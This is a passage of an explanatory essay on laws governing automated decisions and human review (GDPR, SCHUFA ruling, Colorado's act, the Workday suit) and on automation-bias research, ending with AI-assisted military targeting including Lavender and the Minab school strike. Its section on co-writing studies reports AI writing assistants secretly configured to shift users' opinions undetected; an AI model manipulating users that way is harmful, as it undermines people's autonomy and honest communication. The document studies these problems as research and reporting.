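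On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the two filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that each employer's recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday was an agent. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

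Workday's best evidence is that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. A rejection alone is therefore weak evidence that the software caused it. But the comparison doesn't rule out unfair scores, because most applications fail anyway and a biased ranker could change which applicants succeed without much changing how many do.

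Workday also says that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them. That may be true, but applicants cannot check without records that Workday and its customers hold, and a filter that people cannot see is hard to challenge or supervise.

### A score that counts as the decision

A similar problem arises in European data protection law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can avoid the article by showing that a human made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that humans at another company had made it.

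A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its business partners made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse sided with SCHUFA. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's highest court whether the score itself could be an automated decision.

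In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself a decision about the person if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Article 22 of the GDPR requires a decision, automated processing and significant effects. The regulation doesn't define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's processing was automated. The effects were significant because the score played a determining role; the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

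The judges also wanted to avoid leaving OQ with a right to an explanation that she couldn't use against either company. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score's logic to her. The bank might have to, but it generally wouldn't have the information. An employer and the developer of its ranker divide the work much as the bank and SCHUFA did.

The ruling makes such scoring unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) finds it less clear that a score can be a decision, and notes that the judges relied heavily on the Wiesbaden court's description of what lenders do. Oddly, under this test the same score can be a decision when it goes to a bank that always follows it but not when it goes to one that only takes it into account,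 so SCHUFA can't tell from the score itself which rules apply. But the score's effect on the borrower also depends on how the bank uses it, which is a fair reason for the law to make the same distinction.

A harder problem is that "strongly" could refer to how often lenders agree with the score or to how much they rely on it. A rate of agreement, like Douer and Meyer's entropy ratio, can't distinguish a loan officer who examines every file from one who opens none. The finding that low scores led to refusal "in almost all cases" shows only agreement, and the judges didn't have to say what would follow if that agreement came from careful checking.

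The law firm Michalsons notes that the case went back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorises the scoring. That court had already expressed doubts, because the German statute regulates the use of a score but not its creation. Two later rulings extended the approach. In December 2023 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied it to software that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work for advisers at the public employment service. The advisers made the final decision, but the software could still fall under Article 22, depending on how far its result determined what they did. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied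 to her data, and that a formula alone was not enough. If the agency claims trade secrets, a court or regulator must see them and weigh the agency's interest in secrecy against her right to an explanation.

### Five tests of the human's part

The SCHUFA ruling settles when a machine's output is important enough to count as the decision, but not how much a human has to do for the decision to be hers. The main laws differ on this, partly because they give human involvement different legal roles. Under the GDPR, the UK's rules and California's, real human involvement takes a decision outside the special rules for automated decisions. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems in any case. In Colorado, a rejected person can ask for human review afterwards.

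The GDPR doesn't explain what "solely" means in Article 22. In guidelines finalized in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities asked for more than token oversight, by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. If a person routinely applies automatic profiles without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took the same approach in 2023 in a dispute over drivers whom Uber had removed from its app, and found that human involvement in several of the removals was little more than symbolic. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. The change would widen an exception but wouldn't define meaningful involvement.

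Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing that involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The act doesn't list what the human must know or do, though ministers can specify by regulation which arrangements count as meaningful involvement. It also reversed the default, so organisations may now make significant automated decisions unless those decisions rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must tell the person about the decision and let her comment, contest it and get a human to intervene.

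**California's privacy regulations** cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

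Article 14 of the EU AI Act is mainly about how developers design high-risk systems, which include software that filters job applications. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override or disregard a result, and stop the system. Another article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for recruitment and the other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

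Colorado has the most detailed definition. The governor signed *Senate Bill 26-189* on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It requires a reviewer to be trained for the task and to have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence available and must not "default to the system output".

| Test | What the person must know | What she must be able to do | What she must actually do |
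|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as regulators read it | Enough to be competent to change the decision | Change the decision | Consider all the relevant data |
| UK act | Not specified | Not specified | Take a meaningful part, judged partly by the extent of profiling |
| California | How to interpret and use the output | Make or change the decision | Review the output and other relevant information |
| EU AI Act | The system's limits, the meaning of its output, the risk of over-reliance | Disregard, override or reverse a result, or stop the system | Oversee its operation, with no set amount of checking per case |
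| Colorado | Intended use, limitations, kinds of input and principal factors behind the output | Approve, modify or override | Consider primary evidence and not default to the output |

The right-hand column is the hardest to enforce. Employers can document a reviewer's authority and training, but a click to agree doesn't show whether the reviewer considered the decision or agreed by reflex. Colorado's requirement of primary evidence helps most here, because an employer can log whether the reviewer opened the application itself. The act requires deployers to keep, for three years, the records reasonably necessary to show compliance, but it doesn't specify that these include what a reviewer read.

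### Colorado's rule on influence and fault

Unlike the GDPR and California's rules, Colorado's act applies to technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or insurance. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect its outcome, for example by constraining, ranking, scoring or recommending. Technology that meets this test is covered even if a human decides with great care. The act doesn't cover software that only summarises or organises information for human review, as long as it produces no score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the result.

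The deployer must announce the technology in advance. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in it, and to explain how to request more information. The person can correct inaccurate data and ask for meaningful human review, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed.

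The act also addresses the question raised in *Mobley*. In a discrimination suit under state law, a court may hold either the developer or the deployer liable and must assign each its share of the fault. The act creates no new joint and several liability, which lets a claimant collect the full damages from any one wrongdoer. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the product as the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for, and only to the extent that the product materially influenced the decision. Workday's argument that employers made all the decisions would therefore not be a complete defense in Colorado if Workday's ranking materially influenced those decisions.

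Companies can't contract out of this either. Developers often ask customers to indemnify them, which means paying whatever a court later orders the developer to pay. The Colorado General Assembly made such terms void where they shift the cost of a party's own acts or omissions that breach the discrimination laws, whether the terms favour the developer or the customer. A developer that met its documentation duties can still rely on an indemnity if the customer used the product in a way the developer did not intend, and both sides may buy insurance.

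The act also bars a company from defending itself by saying that software made the decision. Connecticut has had a similar bar for employers since 1 October 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Colorado's rule for dividing fault names only developers and deployers, so an individual recruiter is not assigned a share. Her mistakes would presumably count towards her employer's share.

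### Three people out of a thousand

Suppose 1,000 people apply for three jobs. The employer's ranker, which another company built, shortlists ten. A recruiter reads all ten applications carefully and picks three. The ranker eliminated 990 applicants before she rejected 7. Picking 3 people out of 1,000 takes about 27 bits of information, and she supplied at most 7 of them.

| Test | The 990 whom the ranker removed | The 7 whom the recruiter passed over |
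|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Automated decision, unlawful without an exception | Probably a human decision |
| UK act | Automated decision, lawful with safeguards | Probably a human decision |
| California | Covered | Not covered if she meets all three requirements |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Oversight required | Oversight required |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Covered | Covered |

After SCHUFA, an employer in the EU would have a weak case for arguing that the recruiter made the only decision and that it covered all 1,000 applicants. Banks in that case followed a bad score almost every time, and here every applicant ranked outside the top ten was rejected. The employer would do better to rely on the exception for contracts. The guidelines of the EU's data protection authorities accept that automated sifting may be necessary when a popular employer receives tens of thousands of applications.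 The need is much less clear with 1,000, which a few people could read in a week or two, but the Commission's rewording would weaken that objection. Under the UK act, the employer does not have to make this argument as long as the ranker uses no sensitive data. In California, an employer that uses such a ranking must give applicants notice and, on request, information. It can avoid offering an opt-out if it uses the tool only to assess ability to do the job and makes sure that the tool works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

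Suppose the software has a button that displays all 1,000 applicants, and the recruiter never presses it. The button has some weight under the AI Act, because Article 14 is largely about what an overseer is able to do. It shouldn't help in California, where she must actually review the relevant information, and it adds little under the GDPR, where regulators look for actual influence on the result. Colorado's act applies whether or not the software has the button.

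The result changes for the other seven if the recruiter takes the top three names without opening a file. Their rejection starts to look automated under the GDPR and the UK act, and it falls within California's rules. The employer then owes them duties it would have avoided if she had been more careful. In Colorado the employer owes them the same notice and explanation however she chose. Her care doesn't change the position of the 990 under any of the five tests or under the theory of injury in *Mobley*, because their applications never reached her.

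In Colorado, the 990 applicants can get a review afterwards by someone who looks at the application itself and doesn't defer to the ranking. That is a substantial right if a handful ask for it, but if several hundred do, the employer will say that reading all their applications is not commercially reasonable, and by then it may have filled the jobs.

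## How well people catch bad candidates

Experiments with passport officers, doctors and members of the public suggest that people often miss software's mistakes. Yet a recruiter who reads all ten shortlisted applications, and has the training and authority to reject any of them, would satisfy most of the legal tests of human involvement. Those tests are based on the assumption that someone in her position will usually notice the software's mistakes.

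### Accepting bad suggestions and missing unflagged problems

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong suggestion even though other evidence contradicts it. In an error of omission, she overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Suppose the news site adds a tool that highlights doubtful claims. An editor makes an error of commission if she deletes a true sentence because the tool highlighted it, and an error of omission if she leaves in a false sentence because the tool didn't highlight it.

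According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers found both errors in aviation and in monitoring tasks with automation that involved no AI. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites two landmark papers from this early work. In 1999, Skitka and colleagues argued that an automated aid may replace some errors with others instead of reducing the total. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reported that the bias persisted after training, and even after explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

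Most of the recent trials test errors of commission, in which a person accepts a wrong suggestion, because researchers can easily plant one. Less is known about errors of omission, which matter a good deal to a selector because a ranker doesn't flag the good candidates it removed.

### Picking from a machine-made list

Checking face recognition results closely resembles choosing from a shortlist. Australian passport officers use software to check whether an applicant already holds a passport under another name. The software searches more than a million photos for the faces most similar to the applicant's, and an officer decides whether any of them is the same person. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on lists of eight such faces. Half of the lists included an older photo of the applicant, and the other half contained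 no match.

The 24 officers who did these checks as part of their daily work were right 48.1% of the time, and 48 untrained people were right 47.6% of the time. Both groups had 18 seconds per list. Anyone who answered "no match" every time would have scored 50%, but caught no fraud. In a benchmark test with police photos, the software put the right face among the top eight about 90% of the time. White and colleagues conclude that human error could halve the accuracy of the whole system.

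The task is difficult partly because the software searches a database of over a million faces for the most similar ones. The wrong faces on its list are therefore harder to reject than faces a person might have picked from a small collection. A ranker of news briefs that rewards plausible-sounding text could have a similar effect, because the false briefs that reach the editor would be the most convincing ones in the pool.

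Rare errors are also harder to spot. Half of the lists in the passport test contained a match, but by one estimate only about 1 in 400 real applications is fraudulent. In the laboratory, people checking photo ID miss a larger share of mismatches when mismatches are rare, so White and colleagues suspect that officers do worse at work than in the test. If the same holds for text, a more accurate generator would produce fewer false briefs, but an editor would be more likely to miss each one.

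The order of a list affects even experts. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes a study published in 2012 in which Dror and colleagues changed the order of prints in 3,680 computer-generated lists of similar fingerprints, then gave the lists to 23 fingerprint examiners as part of their normal casework. The examiners spent longer on whichever print came first and more often called it a match, whether or not it was one. They made false identifications near the top even when the true match was further down the same list. The position of the true match also affected how often they wrongly ruled it out.

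People may pick an option even when none is correct. Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 American adults to play the part of facial examiners. Each saw a surveillance photo of a criminal and three faces that a program had supposedly found. All three faces were of presumably innocent people. The participants could answer "none of them", but 74% picked somebody in one task and 57% in another. In the first task, each face came with a randomly assigned confidence score. A high score made a face look more similar to the criminal's but didn't affect whom people picked.

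In the second task, the faces came with randomly assigned biographical notes, which affected the choice. Of those who picked somebody, 51% chose the man with a record of similar crimes. Another 26% chose a man who, according to his note, was in prison at the time of the crime. That suggests careless reading, and only 14% of participants made fewer than two errors on a six-item attention check. The researchers think inattention weakened the effect of the notes. It may also have raised the number who picked somebody, so I would not apply the 74% figure to professionals.

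The earlier calculation underestimates the chance that an editor will have no good option, because it assumes that errors are independent. If the generator misreads a court document the same way each time, all eight briefs may accuse the same innocent person. Comparing the briefs would then make the editor more confident in the mistake.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The clearest estimate from before the recent language-model trials comes from Dratsch and colleagues (2023), whose study the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most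 experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the design of a 2025 trial in Pakistan. The trial tested 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

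Doctors given sound advice in all six cases scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice in three of them scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The drop in the flawed cases was probably larger, about 28 points if scores in the other three were unaffected. The training wasn't enough to prevent this drop, but the trial can't show how much it helped because every doctor had taken the course.

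Doctors can check a suggestion more easily if it comes with sources, but the sources can also mislead them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 questions. They answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Judging the citations made sense, since the AI was right 93% of the time when most raters found a supporting citation and 66% of the time when they didn't.

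Doctors were more likely to abandon a right answer when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong one. Those who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no such support, but in only 8 of 23 cases where they did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so harder questions may account for part of the difference. But the result is worrying for anyone who relies on source links as a safeguard, because these doctors had looked at the sources.

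The rate at which people give in to bad advice depends heavily on which decisions are counted. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 AI-assisted estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of them, or 7%, wrong advice led the expert to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%. This is far lower than the mammogram result, but the two are not directly comparable because the 560 include estimates for which the advice was right. In the dermatology data, doctors switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 3% of all decisions, but in 35% of those where they were right and the AI was wrong. The 3% figure is more useful for estimating total harm, and the 35% figure for judging how well a reviewer resists a mistake.

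### Whether expertise protects people

Expertise usually helps, but time in the job may not. In the passport study, seven specialist examiners scored 69.1%, about 20 points higher than the ordinary officers. They made fewer wrong identifications but missed as many true matches. Accuracy was unrelated to years of employment in either group, and individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. White and colleagues couldn't tell whether the examiners had benefited from training, feedback or natural ability. A 2026 review of medical studies, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that experts and more self-confident users were less likely to follow wrong advice.

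Results also vary with the task. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study, found that participants, mostly nurses, reported trusting wrong recommendations less than right ones but accepted half of the wrong ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists classifying images relied mainly on their own judgement.

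People may also defer to AI more in experiments than in practice, because a wrong answer in an experiment harms nobody. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, in which doctors' notes looked much the same whether or not the chatbot had assisted with the referral. This is evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's reports wholesale, but it is little evidence of what they would have done with a wrong report.

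### When suggestions change the person choosing

The studies so far measure whether people find a fixed right answer. But much writing has no single right answer, and the suggestions can change the opinions people use to choose among them.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided. Others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, which the researchers had secretly configured to argue for one side. The assistant's side affected both what people wrote and the views they reported in a later survey. Most participants didn't notice the bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023).

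*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two further experiments by members of the same team, with 2,582 people in total, on topics including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. People who saw the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, according to the Science News article *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The shift also appeared among those who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of the people with AI support called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that warnings before or after the task made no difference.

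The drafts a selector rejects can therefore still influence her. An editor who reads eight briefs that all treat a suspect as guilty may choose the mildest and still end up believing he is guilty. The experiments measured opinions soon after people used assistants that pushed hard for one side, so ordinary products may have weaker or shorter effects. But it would be hard to hold a selector responsible for correcting a shift in opinion that most participants couldn't detect in themselves.

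### When a person improves the result

People miss many mistakes, but they may correct enough others to be worth involving. Testing this requires comparing a person working with AI against both the person alone and the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured all three. On average, the combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. These differences are in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

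The average hides a large split. Where people were better than the AI to begin with, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own by 0.54. One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss used the same design, and an equally accurate AI, for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
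| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the machine. The person had the final say in nearly all of these experiments, and people who could barely tell a fake review from a real one were bad at deciding when to overrule the machine.

The type of task mattered too. When the task was to choose from a fixed set of options, people working with AI did worse by 0.27 than the better of the two alone. When the task was to create something, they did better by 0.19, though that gain was not clearly different from zero. Many firms are now moving workers from creating to choosing, where these figures suggest people add less. Some jobs involve both, such as when an editor picks a draft and then rewrites it.

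More recent evidence is broadly similar. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. The second comparison rested on only 171 of the 1,955 measurements, and the authors did only small checks of the agents' work. Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although the analysis can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

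Trials with doctors fit this pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors. Those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors improved whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own, but doctors working with the AI still didn't clearly do better than the AI alone.

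The person may be worth keeping despite a lower average score, because she might catch the few mistakes that would do the most damage, and an average of test scores can't show whether she does. But a firm that cites her presence as a safeguard should have some evidence that she catches them.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green thinks governments usually lack such evidence. He examined 41 laws and policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, fourteen stressed that a human keeps discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". Those seven generally called for a reviewer who has the authority to disagree, understands the system, and considers all the relevant information, much like the newer laws in California and Colorado.

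He argues that none of this reliably protects people. Reviewers who can override an algorithm often do so badly. In several American jurisdictions, judges overrode recommendations to release defendants and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations can increase trust in wrong advice. People also give extra weight to the factors an algorithm emphasises, even when they don't follow its recommendation.

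Green also argues that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing because the judges kept their discretion. It upheld one sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the court's concerns about error and bias apply again.

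The rules also move blame towards the person nearest the decision. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false face-recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed its operators. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible for putting such a tool into use.

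Green's argument is strong against a law that counts any reviewer as a safeguard, but weaker against a review process that someone has tested. He mentions an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he calls the limits of better-designed oversight an open question.

### Judging first and other measures that help

The best-known way to reduce deference is to ask people to decide before they see the AI's answer. This is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", design features that make a person think before accepting a suggestion. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which these features reduced over-reliance, and Green agrees that they can help. But *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a 2026 paper on face matching, calls the evidence preliminary.

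Giving an answer first doesn't fully protect people from being swayed by an AI. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed. The dermatologists had also committed to an answer first. A recorded first answer still lets others see when the software changed a reviewer's mind, which helps in deciding who was responsible for the change.

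The municipality's recruiter and hiring manager already did something like this when each scored the CVs before they met. Two of the three ways of adding the hiring tool would remove that step. An editor can read the court file and note who faces which charge before she sees a brief, though she can't judge the brief itself until then.

According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance on AI when checking its output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the exact line of a court record makes a claim in a brief easy to check, but a fluent paragraph about why the brief is reliable doesn't help the reader check it.

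Changes to the list could reduce the effects of ranking. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a proposal to hide the computer's scores from fingerprint examiners and shuffle the candidates, but says the idea needs more research. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding faces of people known to be innocent, so that anyone who picks one has clearly made an error. They also suggest reminding users that the right person may not be on the list, and having a colleague check the first user's verdict without knowing what it was.

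### What a selector can reasonably notice

It is reasonable to expect an editor to notice a contradiction between two things in front of her. If the brief names one person and the court file open beside it names another, she should catch the difference, provided she has time to read both. She should also catch a claim that conflicts with something she already knows well. In both cases, she has evidence that doesn't depend on how fluently the machine writes.

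She is unlikely to catch a false claim just by reading it if nothing on her screen contradicts it. She also can't notice that a better brief was among the 56 the ranker removed. She should open any citation that appears to support the accusation, but the dermatologists' results suggest that even a conscientious person may misread a source that seems to agree with the AI. Failing to check the source is plain carelessness, unlike checking it and drawing the wrong conclusion.

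Many cases fall between these, and the deployer can measure what reviewers catch in them. White and colleagues propose inserting known matches into the lists that passport officers check at work. A news site could do the same with briefs it knows are false, as long as it withdrew them before publication. If trained editors with the same documents and time caught nine out of ten, missing an obvious one would count against an editor. If they caught only half, one miss would be little evidence against her, and the site would know that its editors were missing half of the false briefs.

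## When candidates arrive faster than people can check them

An editor can catch a false name by comparing a brief with the court file, but only if she has time to read both. The time she has is a matter of division:

time per candidate = reviewers × hours ÷ candidates

One reviewer who receives 1,000 candidates in 24 hours and takes no breaks has about 86 seconds to check each one. A deployer can use the same arithmetic to work out how many reviewers it needs for checks of a given length.

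| Length of each check | Reviewer hours for 1,000 candidates | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 86 seconds | 24 | 3 |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 11 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 63 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 | 250 |

If candidates arrive faster than the staff can check them, the deployer can let them queue, discard some, release some unchecked or shorten the checks. Queuing or discarding candidates wastes the speed the deployer bought the software for, and unchecked releases look bad in the records. Shorter checks are the easiest to hide, because the records still show a person's approval for every candidate.

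A quick check can still be a real decision. An editor can reject a brief about the wrong town in five seconds. But a reviewer with 86 seconds can't find out whether an accusation in a brief is true if it takes four minutes to open the court file and find the right page. When she approves the brief, she decides to publish it without anyone having determined that it is accurate.

### Twenty seconds for each name

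In AI-assisted military targeting, software suggests people or places to attack and an officer approves them. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described such a system, Lavender, in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, relying on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to militant groups and, early in the war, marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, and having "zero added value as a human". By this account, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names, found Lavender right about 90% of the time, and then let officers rely on it without examining the intelligence behind each name.

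At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. At half an hour each, it would take more than 2,300 days. If the 10% error rate held across the list, about 3,700 people were on it wrongly, and checking the target's sex would have caught only the women among them. Spending two minutes on that same check would have caught no more, because the officer needed time to look at different evidence, such as why Lavender had marked the name.

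The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition. The two accounts are partly compatible, since an army can require independent examination while its officers spend 20 seconds on each target. Records of how long analysts spent on each name, and which files they opened, would settle much of the disagreement.

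### Maven and the strike on Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days, according to *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, a Washington Institute article by US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan. They used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources to identify and prioritise targets. Anthropic's language model Claude provided an additional "reasoning layer" within it.

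A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that figure doesn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing each target. The number of reviewers is not public, and officials had been developing possible Iranian targets for several years, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. The same article cites a Washington Post report that the lists of potential targets grew by hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, which would have left less time to recheck old ones.

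On the first day, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 182. The UN mission attributed the strike to the United States, and so did the US military's own preliminary inquiry, according to two officials quoted in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

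There is also strong evidence that the intelligence was out of date. The school had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported from an analysis of satellite images that the school had separate entrances by early 2016 and that a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that US military records still labelled the site a Guard facility.

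Claims about why nobody corrected the label rest on unnamed sources. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three of them told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", the military had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, even though the targeting platform displayed alerts. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had recommended the site for attack on the first day and that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted its recommendations too much. They also said that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts.

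These accounts suggest different failures. Overconfidence in a recommendation is automation bias, but someone who dismisses an alert to save time is not deferring to the software. Both could have happened, since the same platform may have produced the recommendation and the alert. Who saw the alert matters, but that is not publicly known.

AI's role is the least certain. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). According to an analysis summarised in heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, the cause was an old database entry combined with a fast, software-supported process, and no language model was responsible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role Claude had played (Stan, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know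 if Claude hit Iran school*, 2026). Claude may not have been the only model involved, since the Pentagon also uses Grok, Elon Musk's AI model, in Maven, according to a government brief described in Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*.

The Pentagon's inquiry could answer some of these questions. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. By early July the military had not ordered a standard intelligence review of what went wrong, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026). An official said the delay was because the failures went back years and needed further examination. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the findings back until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, three weeks after the vote, according to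 O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

### Verification, command and the state

International law places duties on the people who plan an attack as well as on whoever gives the final approval. Under Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those who "plan or decide upon" an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and must cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Under another article, attackers must presume that a school is not in military use if they are in doubt. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but customary law also binds them to take feasible precautions.

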